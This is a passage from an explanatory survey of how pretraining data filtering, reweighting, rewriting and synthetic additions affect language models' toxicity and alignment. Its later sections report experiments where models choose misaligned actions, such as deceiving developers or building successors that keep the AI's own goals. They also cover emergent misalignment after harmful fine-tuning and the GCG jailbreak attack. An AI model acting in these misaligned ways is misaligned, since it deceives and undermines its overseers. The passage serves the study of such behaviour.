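In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) examined which people disappear from a corpus when developers filter it. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their data, and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out. Some developers use only trusted sources such as Wikipedia, or pages recommended on Reddit. Others use quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists, web address lists or human reviewers. A few mention only an internal safety policy.

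The reports for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, describe no such strategy. Google's report on its Gemma models says little more than that the developers used heuristics and classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that interest in filtering pre-training data rose after researchers criticised large web corpora in 2021, and has since shifted to post-training. Developers who don't mention filtering may still have done it, but outsiders can't check.

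The researchers then ran seven filters on the same five samples from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names in the text and looked them up in a database, drawn mainly from Wikidata, that records the gender, birthplace and ethnic group of 10.8 million people. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people whose origins lie outside the West, including minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. An average sample had 128,025 mentions, of which 67% were of Western men.

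The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, used for The Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
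| Quality: similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality: similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five toxicity filters remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Perspective's gap (0.11% versus 0.13%) means little, since it amounts to about four mentions per sample. Profanity-check and fastText remove mentions of Western women three to four times as often as mentions of Western men.

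The women's occupations partly explain this. Among Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Among post-colonial women, "model" was in the top five for the removed text but not for the unfiltered text. For men, the occupations removed were much the same as those in the text as a whole.

The effect on the corpus is consistent but small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% (calculated from the rates in the table) after the C4 word list, the harshest of the five toxicity filters. The OpenWebText quality filter raises their share to 24.7%. If a developer applied both filters, women would account for a larger share of mentions than in the crawl, for reasons unrelated to harm.

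The experiment also can't detect the removal of a page about "lesbians" or "Muslims" that names nobody, because its database contains only people with a Wikidata entry. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite two 2021 papers, one by Albert Xu and colleagues and one by Dodge and colleagues, as earlier evidence that filters for harmful content damage vulnerable groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the paper by Dodge and colleagues, linked C4's filtering to a loss of the words that name such groups.

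The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. The C4 list's most frequent matches are mainly about sex and pornography, and the top one, "dick", is also short for Richard. HateBase's most frequent matches include "slave", "blacks" and, oddly, "married to". Filtering with HateBase could therefore remove a history of slavery that a list of words for pornography would leave in.

The three classifiers overlap only partly. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, which are presumably the most obvious cases, but only 35.8% of those fastText flagged. About three quarters of the sentences flagged by fastText or profanity-check were flagged by only one of them, so filtering with these tools removed rather different kinds of text from Dolma and The Pile.

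Quality filters do not fill the gap. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many of the sentences flagged by the toxicity filters passed each quality filter.

| Quality filter | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

For the Wikipedia filter, the paper's text gives 93.5% for flagged sentences, but its table gives 90.5%. The calculations below use the table. Both filters keep flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences in general, so the flagged share of the corpus rises. A quality filter therefore can't be relied on to remove toxic text as a side effect, although some of the flagged sentences are false alarms like "married to", and well-written pages about crime or slavery would rightly pass a quality filter.

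### Changing sampling weights

A developer can multiply a document's weight w(d) by a factor that depends on its score, instead of dropping the document. If the factor is 0.25, training uses a random quarter of the documents that receive it, and if the factor is 3, training uses each document three times. The model still learns from the downweighted content, but trains on less of it.

Reweighting is the natural way to change a balance. If supporting text has weight S and opposing text has weight O, multiplying the opposing text by

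k = S(1 − B₀) / (O(1 + B₀))

produces any chosen balance B₀. For Dolma, where Ceron and colleagues' classifier labelled 4.26% of documents left-leaning and 1.55% right-leaning, k is 2.75 for a balance of zero. The developer can use each right-leaning document 2.75 times on average, or keep 36% of the left-leaning ones.

Repeating right-leaning text and cutting left-leaning text both make B zero, but they result in different models. Repeating raises the partisan share of the corpus from 5.8% to about 8.3%, while cutting lowers it to about 3.2%. A developer who wants a model to know both sides' arguments would prefer repeating, while one who wants it to encounter less partisan writing would prefer cutting.

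Reweighting balances a corpus only if the classifier's labels are accurate. If many of the documents labelled right-leaning are neutral, as the error rates discussed earlier allow, most of the repeated text will be material such as recipes and match reports. Using each right-leaning document in Dolmino, OLMo 2's mid-training data, three times would equalise the amounts of left- and right-leaning text, but it would mostly repeat the same blogs and add hardly any text from conservative newspapers. Setting the weights by source as well as by stance would help, provided the pool still contains the underrepresented sources.

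### Labelling, rewriting and adding

In conditional training, the developer scores each passage and labels it by placing a marker before it, such as one for "good" or one for "bad". Training then proceeds as usual, and the model learns which kind of text follows each marker. To get harmless output, the developer starts the prompt with the "good" marker. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to pre-training, using scores meant to reflect what people prefer. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that it produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did, for models with around 100 million parameters.

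A labelled corpus still contains all the harmful text, so the model learns it, and anyone who can supply the "bad" marker can prompt the model to produce it. The classifier's errors also end up in the labels. With the middle threshold in the example above, 0.4% of the text marked "good" would be harmful, the same share that a filter would leave behind. The 107,000 false alarms do less damage than they would with a filter, because the model still trains on those documents, although under the wrong marker.

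Rewriting uses a language model to replace a document with a new version, usually with instructions to keep the facts and change the manner or the stance. The model trained on the new version learns whatever the rewriter kept or made up. Rewriting takes far more compute than filtering because a language model has to generate every token of the new text.

Adding documents keeps all the old ones in the training data. The new documents can come from other collections or from a language model. They lower a label's prevalence only by dilution, so halving the toxic share of a trillion-token corpus takes another trillion clean tokens. Changing the balance takes less new text, because B ignores neutral text. By the classifier's count, adding right-leaning documents amounting to 2.7% of Dolma would bring its balance to zero.

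### Safety Pretraining, a combined pipeline

Maini and colleagues combined filtering, rewriting, new text and labels to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They started with a mixture of educational web pages selected from FineWeb, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, so even their "raw" data was much milder than a web crawl.

Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. This raises recall but also causes more false alarms, which the researchers accepted because they mainly wanted to keep harmful pages out of the safe group.

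| Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the page unchanged |
| 1 to 3 | Rewrite it with context and warnings |
| 4 or 5 | Turn it into a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turn the dialogue into an educational article |

Llama 3.1 8B produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, using 12 prompts for different formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures. Its instructions were to explain why a subject is sensitive and to make each sentence safe even when read on its own.

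One of the published examples shows that rewriting can give the model a clear moral stance but less history. The original page has a postcard of the lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. It describes the three Black victims and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were "a very painful part of our history" and connects them with racism. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the town, the year, the number of victims and the trade in souvenirs. It also describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention.

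To create the refusal dialogues, a language model invented a harmful request based on a page and wrote a polite refusal with reasons. Many of the requests concern fraud, hacking or harassment. The "moral education" articles make the same points in the style of an educational website, so that the lesson isn't limited to conversations.

The last component is a harmfulness tag, a special token that the researchers inserted at random positions in unsafe passages, up to 5% of the passage's length. They never inserted it in safe text. The model learns to expect the tag near harmful content, and a procedure called Safe Beam Search uses that expectation when the model writes:

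1. Extend several candidate texts by one token each.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the next token would be the harmfulness tag.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining candidates and repeat.

Maini and colleagues measured safety at three points by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model goes along with. In the base models, which continued harmful text, the rate was 44% after standard pre-training and 11% after safety pre-training. All the models then received the same kind of instruction tuning, including examples of refusals, and the researchers describe the resulting rates as near zero. After they fine-tuned the models on school arithmetic problems, which are unrelated to safety, the standard model's rate rose to 38.8%. They say it nearly quadrupled, which would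 put the rate before fine-tuning at about 10%, higher than "near zero" suggests.

They used this last test to find out which parts of the pipeline matter. Each row of the table adds something to the row above, except the second, which replaces the raw data.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Average on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Pages with score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
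| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | no result |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + harmfulness tags | 8.4% | no result |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but they tested only one small model and a very strict filter, which dropped everything with a score of 1 or more. A filter that removed only pages scoring 4 or 5 might have done better.

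Tags lower the rate most, by 11.6 points, followed by rewriting at 10.2 (measured from the filtered data), refusal dialogues at 8.5 and moral education at 5.1. The paper nevertheless credits moral education with the largest gain. Each figure depends on the order in which the researchers added the parts. The refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, which rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, so their gain is weaker evidence that the model's general leanings have changed.

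The tags worked much better in pre-training than in fine-tuning. When a normally pre-trained model had tags only in its instruction data, the attack success rate after the arithmetic training was about 30%. A tag density of 5% gave a lower rate than 3% or 10%.

The average benchmark scores hardly changed, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.2% with raw data to 33.3% with rewriting, refusals and moral education. One would expect a small loss like this if rewriting drops names and dates. The evidence on unnecessary refusals is mixed. The researchers found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, but they mention a modest loss in the paper's introduction.

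### Choosing documents near a target in value space

The toxicity pipeline needs only a scale from safe to harmful. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to select documents by several values at once. They place each language model at a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension for each value on Schwartz's original list. To find the point, they ask the model 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and convert its answers into ten scores.

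A developer who wants to move the model chooses a target point v*. Each candidate document also gets a position v(d), and the developer keeps it if

‖v(d) − v*‖ ≤ ε,

where the left side is the distance to the target and ε is a chosen radius. The developer also downsamples documents that reinforce the unwanted orientation, then continues pre-training on the result.

Zhang and colleagues describe this procedure but report no training run that used it. They recommend it as a last resort, after prompting, asking the model to reason before it answers, and fine-tuning have all failed to change a value. Their results cover only those three methods. In Qwen2.5 7B, one of the two models they tried to change, none of the three shifted the value of tradition by the required amount, so they assigned that value to pre-training by default. They list this single case as a 100% match in a later validation,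 but the match means only that the three methods also failed on a second dataset. It is not evidence that pre-training would succeed.

Their description also leaves gaps for a developer to fill. The function that is supposed to give a document its position converts answers on a survey scale into value scores, so it can't be applied to a web page. A document classifier would have to replace it, and the best one Yeste and Rosso tested for the 19 refined values had a macro-F1 of 0.33. The procedure also doesn't cover documents that are far from the target without opposing it, such as recipes and software manuals, which express hardly any values. Dropping all such documents would remove most of the corpus.

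Even with perfect scores, the distance rule may select the wrong documents. Suppose the only values are tradition and self-direction, with a target of 0.5 on each. A sermon at (0.9, 0.1) and a free-thinker's manifesto at (0.1, 0.9) average to the target, but each is 0.57 away from it. A radius of 0.3 would exclude both and keep texts that express both values moderately. A corpus of these moderate texts can have the same average as a mix of sermons and manifestos, and Zhang and colleagues offer no evidence about which would bring a model closer to the target.

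### Combining value scores with quality scores and domain mixing

A toxicity or value filter is only one step among several, and the later steps change its result. If P is the prevalence of a label before a quality filter, then afterwards it is

P × (share of labelled text kept) / (share of all text kept).

At the rates Stranisci and Hardmeier measured, a flagged share of 4% would rise to 4.3% after the Wikipedia filter and to 5.0% after the OpenWebText filter. A developer who sets a threshold to reach a certain prevalence should therefore check the prevalence again after the quality filter.

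Another option is to combine the scores, most simply as a weighted sum, and keep the documents with the highest totals. Gains on one measure then offset losses on another. Suppose the total is quality minus toxicity. A polished racist pamphlet with a quality of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.6 gets 0.3, so it ranks above a clumsy, mildly rude comment with a quality of 0.3 and a toxicity of 0.2, which gets 0.1. A separate toxicity threshold of 0.5 would remove the pamphlet however well it was written. It therefore makes sense to use thresholds for content that a developer never wants and a weighted sum for qualities that can reasonably be traded against each other.

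The weights can also come from experiments. Xu and colleagues describe several methods that rate documents on more than one dimension. One of them, Meta-rater, learns a weight for each rating and gives the largest to educational value. Selecting by writing style with another, QuRating, gave the lowest perplexity (the smallest average error in predicting the next token) but hardly improved on random selection in later tasks. The learned weights therefore depend on the goal used to learn them. If a developer added a toxicity or tradition score and learned the weights from science and arithmetic benchmarks, the new score's weight would depend only on how much it helped with those benchmarks. Developers who care about values for their own sake have to include a measure of them in the goal or set the weight by hand.

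Domain mixing can partly reverse the effect of a toxicity filter. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion tokens, including 1 billion from forums, and the filter removes 20% of the forum text and 2% of the rest. Forums then supply 8.3% of the tokens. If the developers have already fixed the forum share at 10%, training will use the remaining posts about 1.2 times each. The model then trains on less toxic forum posts, but on almost as much forum text as before.

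Xu and colleagues also describe QuaDMix, which combines quality scores with domain labels to balance quality and diversity. A value score could be used the same way, with a separate threshold for each domain, but setting those thresholds would again require human-labelled samples from every domain.

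## What changes in the model when the corpus changes

Developers can use any of these methods to bring a corpus to a chosen level of toxicity or value balance, but that level doesn't determine how the model will behave. To measure the effect of changing the corpus, researchers train models the same way on corpora with controlled differences, then compare the models. Training from scratch is expensive, so most of the models are small, and only one model was trained on some corpora. The base models mostly changed in the direction the corpus would suggest, but some of the differences reversed after post-training.

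### Toxicity filters on C4 and The Pile

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on variants of two corpora, C4 and The Pile. They used a version of C4 without its word-list filter, scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective API, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

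They measured toxic generation by having the models continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts and prompts about gender, race and religion, then scoring the continuations with Perspective. To measure toxicity recognition, they fine-tuned each model to classify the texts in four test sets of hateful or offensive language. They also tested the models on about 30 question-answering datasets. The table gives the average changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

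| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halves toxic generation, though the true reduction may be smaller because Perspective both filtered the corpus and scored the output. The model's ability to recognize toxicity falls much less, but its average score over the four tests drops with every stricter threshold, in both C4 and The Pile. A one-point difference on a single test means little, because Longpre and colleagues published two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test.

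A strict filter also leaves less text to train on, which Longpre and colleagues say may explain the losses in question answering. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the model's answers improved when the inverse filter removed 8% of C4.

They also tested a quality filter on C4. It improved question answering but raised toxic generation by 7 to 11%, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters keep toxic sentences at a higher rate than other sentences. However, removing the highest-quality documents instead also raised toxic generation, by about 10%, so a model's toxicity doesn't simply rise or fall with the quality scores of its training documents.

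A source's effect on toxic generation also had little to do with its size. Removing books, about 7% of The Pile, lowered toxic generation by 6%. Removing academic papers, 13% of the data, lowered it by only 1%, and removing Wikipedia, 2% of the data, raised it by 4%.

### Adding 4chan posts to C4

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic generation before any post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether a more toxic corpus still produces a more toxic model after developers have tried to detoxify the model. They trained Olmo-1B models, which have one billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous and largely unmoderated forum. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens, raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models with different random seeds at each step.

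Increasing the share of 4chan text in the training data, up to 20%, made the base models' output more toxic. It also made the models better at detecting toxicity, as in the earlier experiment. A moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

To find out why detection improved, Li, Chen and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to distinguish toxic from harmless texts. Each probe used the activations of only one attention head, a small component that combines information from different tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 of these heads. The average accuracy of the probes was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is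 small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more heads whose probes were highly accurate.

Activation steering, one of the detoxification methods the researchers tested, relies on those heads. Each time the model produced a token, they shifted the activations of 30 selected heads away from the direction associated with toxicity. Steering doesn't alter the model's parameters, and a developer can adjust the size of the shift.

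### Why rare features are hard to steer

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of toxic text in terms of geometry. On their account, a model represents each feature of a text, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its activations. There are more features than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. If v(i) is the direction of feature i, with length 1, then its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

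E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i.

The overlap is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two directions along the same line. Moving the activations a distance a along v(i) also moves them a × (v(i) · v(j)) along v(j). If toxicity and informality have an overlap of 0.8, steering the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from informality, and the model loses some of its ability to write casually. With an overlap of 0.2, they would move only 2 units away from informality.

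The researchers tested the idea on a toy network that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. With those numbers, some pair of features must have an overlap of at least

√((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)) = 0.43.

The 12 features came from three random sequence generators, and the researchers made one generator's output rare in the training data. That generator's features were more entangled than the others. As they added more of its sequences, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average of the rest.

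By analogy, toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, and adding 4chan posts gives the model enough examples to represent it more separately from other features. The evidence for this in the Olmo models is probe accuracy, which is less direct than a measurement of entanglement would be.

### Toxicity after prompting, steering and post-training

The next table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Each cell gives toxicity on ToxiGen (a test set of texts about minority groups), toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and loss on ordinary web text. Toxicity is Perspective's score from 0 to 100. A higher loss means the treatment has made the model worse at predicting text in general.

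| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model is more toxic than the C4 model on both test sets, but with any of the treatments it is less toxic. Medium and strong steering raise its loss more than they raise the C4 model's, so comparing the two at the same strength overstates its advantage. The C4 model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering have about the same loss. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).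 Its advantage is clearest with weak steering, which lowers toxicity on both test sets and raises loss only a little.

The researchers also applied ordinary post-training at different shares of 4chan text. Each cell gives toxicity on ToxiGen and then on RealToxicityPrompts.

| 4chan share | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 / 28.0 | 38.9 / 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 / 26.2 | 33.9 / 19.9 |
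| 10% | 37.6 / 25.8 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 / 25.8 | 26.9 / 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 / 26.4 | 29.3 / 16.0 |

Adding 4chan text to C4 makes little difference to the model's toxicity after fine-tuning but a large difference after preference optimisation. A developer who chose the less toxic corpus, C4 alone, would have the more toxic model after preference optimisation.

With steering, toxicity is lowest when 4chan text makes up 10% of the training data. It rises again at higher shares but stays below that of the model trained only on C4. With preference optimisation, the best results are at 10 to 15%. Li, Chen and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general rule and advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

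GCG is an attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts with the C4 model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is small by current standards. Its largest training corpus had 26 billion tokens, less than 1% of OLMo 2's. All the added toxic text came from one forum, and its posts differ from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity. The main comparison includes no model trained on the same amount of harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit may come from informal conversation in general.

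The lowest 4chan share tested, 5%, is also higher than the 2 to 4% of toxic documents that Mendu and colleagues found in three web corpora, although they define toxicity differently. The results are therefore stronger evidence about adding a lot of toxic text than about leaving in the small amount that a normal crawl contains. They still agree with one result from *Safety Pretraining*, in which filtering alone made a model less safe.

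### Text about AI systems

A corpus can also affect a model through the behaviour it describes. Many texts, from science fiction to AI safety research, describe AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. Researchers call this behaviour misaligned because it conflicts with what the developers intended. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on these texts makes models more likely to choose misaligned actions.

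The test consists of 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals, or make it preserve the AI's own goals while appearing to follow the developers'. Of the questions, 2,671 draw on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 draw on a textbook. The prompt begins by telling the tested model that it is an AI. Each question appears in four formats, with the two actions in both orders.

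The researchers compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training text, which included multiple-choice questions to prepare the models for the test format.

For one model, the researchers filtered out text about AI. They removed every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", or that contained both a word such as "robot" and a negative word such as "dangerous". They replaced these documents, which made up 9.3% of the pre-training data, with repeats of others.

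For two other models, they left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. The documents include news articles, research papers and stories about AIs in situations like those in the article-based questions. The AIs choose the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so that they could use those questions as a held-out test.

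The table gives the share of questions on which the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The misaligned examples raised the rate by only six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

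Two limitations weaken the evidence from the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. First, a model that always picked the first action would score 50%, because each question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model, which scored 45%, had the strongest preference for one position, so its score may partly reflect that preference. Second, the researchers trained only one model on each corpus, at about $35,000 each, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Random variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but it could explain part of the smaller differences.

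The filter also removed much more than negative descriptions of AI. "Machine Learning" and "Transformers" were among the terms that triggered it most often, and it flagged a podcast transcript that advertises a course on professional networking. The loss of stories about dangerous AIs may therefore not be the only reason the rate was lower after filtering.

### The same models after post-training

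All four models then had the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimisation. The first two columns below give the misaligned choices without further instruction. For the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Corpus | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, with description |
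|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 29% | 34% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% | 25% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 13% | 10% | 9% |

The model with aligned examples still has the lowest rate, but by a smaller margin. Surprisingly, the model with misaligned examples has gone from the highest rate to the second lowest. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation like the one for 4chan text, that early exposure to unwanted behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

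But the timing of the exposure seems to matter. When the researchers added misaligned examples only during mid-training, the finished model's rate on the article questions was 45%, ten points higher than the unfiltered model's. A developer therefore can't count on post-training to make misaligned examples beneficial.

The timing of the aligned examples also mattered. The researchers tried adding them throughout training, only in mid-training, and in a short extra stage at the end with one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives the rates on the article questions.

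| Aligned examples added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout, 5.5 billion tokens | 9% | 13% |
| In mid-training, 0.5 billion tokens | 6% | 24% |
| In an extra final stage, 0.5 billion tokens | 1% | 15% |

Examples added latest in training had the largest effect on the base model. After post-training, the model that saw the examples throughout training did best, but the model that saw them only in the final stage came close with a tenth as much synthetic text. Tice and colleagues cannot clearly explain why the mid-training version did worse.

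To test whether further training on unrelated tasks would undo the effect, they then fine-tuned the finished models on about 730 million tokens of Python programming tasks and multiple-choice questions. The misalignment rates generally stayed close to their post-training levels.

However, none of the corpora consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, and all of them became broadly misaligned. One fine-tuned version of the model whose corpus included aligned examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

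### Objections to the AI experiment

The most obvious objection is that the synthetic documents resemble the test. For each article-based question, the corpus contained about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action. A model could score well by repeating what AIs do in these documents, without any broader change in behaviour.

Tice and colleagues reply that the rate also fell on the textbook questions, for which they had written no documents. This rules out simple memorisation of the answers, but it is weaker evidence of a general change, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on many of the same themes.

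Tice and colleagues' own tests with fiction suggest that the effect is fairly specific. In one, they used mid-training text that included about 880 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These synthetic stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted synthetic documents did, although the documents had only half a billion tokens. Tice and colleagues accept that the main reason may be the targeted documents' similarity to the test questions. Another possible reason is that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery.

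The models also differed little on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The model with aligned examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy before post-training, but most such differences disappeared afterwards.

A second objection is that a model trained without text about AI risk may lack the knowledge to recognise a dangerous action. Tice and colleagues agree that their filtered model probably lacks this knowledge, and they recommend adding aligned examples to an unfiltered corpus instead. Many of those examples describe the misaligned option and why the AI rejects it, so the model still learns about the danger. Filtering added little benefit once the aligned examples were present. After post-training, the two versions scored 16% with filtering and 13% without it, and the order reversed when the prompt included the description of a harmless assistant. The researchers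 still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

Including the aligned examples throughout training lowered the model's average score on seven general benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.45, with the largest losses on two tests of everyday science and physical reasoning. When the examples were added only late in training, the average was 0.47.

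The finished 7B versions of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, which are similar in size but had no such synthetic documents in their training, chose the misaligned action on 17% and 15% of the article questions, close to the 13% for the model trained with aligned examples. Both OLMo models are more capable, and their training differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause. But other changes to training can apparently bring a model to a similar rate.

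The test is also simple, since it only measures which of two described actions a model picks. Models of this size can't carry out the complex tasks in which misaligned behaviour would do most damage. GPT-5.2 picked the misaligned action on fewer than 1% of the questions when the prompt described it as a harmless assistant, and on 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI. A capable model can therefore clearly tell which answer is right, so the questions are a poor test of difficult decisions.

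### What one per cent of the text does to a corpus figure

The aligned documents would hardly change the usual figures for the corpus, because they make up five billion of its 500 billion tokens and so change the prevalence of any label by at most one percentage point. A toxicity classifier probably couldn't distinguish the aligned documents from the misaligned ones, since a news report about an AI that deceives its developers doesn't have to contain any insults.

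A balance calculated only from text about AI would do better, but it would still understate the effect. The filter removed 46.5 billion tokens from the pre-training corpus. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all this text described AI systems negatively. Adding five billion tokens of positive text would then change the balance from −1 to

B = (5 − 46.5) / (5 + 46.5) = −0.81.

By this measure, the corpus would still be overwhelmingly negative about AI, yet the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. But much of the removed text isn't about how AIs behave, so a narrower label would show a larger change in balance. The best predictor of the model's choices might be a label such as "an AI faces a high-stakes decision and explains its choice". A developer would have to know which behaviour mattered before choosing such a label.

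### Later tests of values added to the corpus

Two later papers tested related methods on other models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They had a language model write first-person comments on about 10% of the documents, judging their content against a written list of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

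The researchers compared models trained with the comments throughout pre-training, only in mid-training, at both stages, or not at all. They also trained a model whose loss excluded the documents that a classifier had rated harmful, so it learned nothing from them. This kept everything else the same, whereas most filtering experiments replace the removed text or train on less data.

After identical post-training, the models trained with the comments from the start followed the principles best. They also chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. Neither filtering alone nor adding comments only in mid-training reduced these choices. The models with early comments prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the others prioritized learning and creativity.

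Mid-training was enough for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training). The benefits shrank when the researchers post-trained the model on the original answers from standard datasets instead of answers in the same style as the comments.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found late insertion efficient. Part of the conflict disappears when the models are compared at the same stage. Minder and colleagues tested finished models, and Tice and colleagues' finished model also did better when it had seen aligned examples throughout training than when it had seen them only in mid-training. The remaining difference may come from the tests, because Tice and colleagues' documents were much closer to their test questions. Minder and colleagues also found that the advantage of starting early grew with scale. On the moral dilemmas,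 it rose from about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 points for the larger model.

Other researchers have started from existing base models and used mid-training to add text about a chosen value, such as compassion in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested how well this training holds up, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading ships to routes and can either follow a charter of seven rules or choose the most profitable option.

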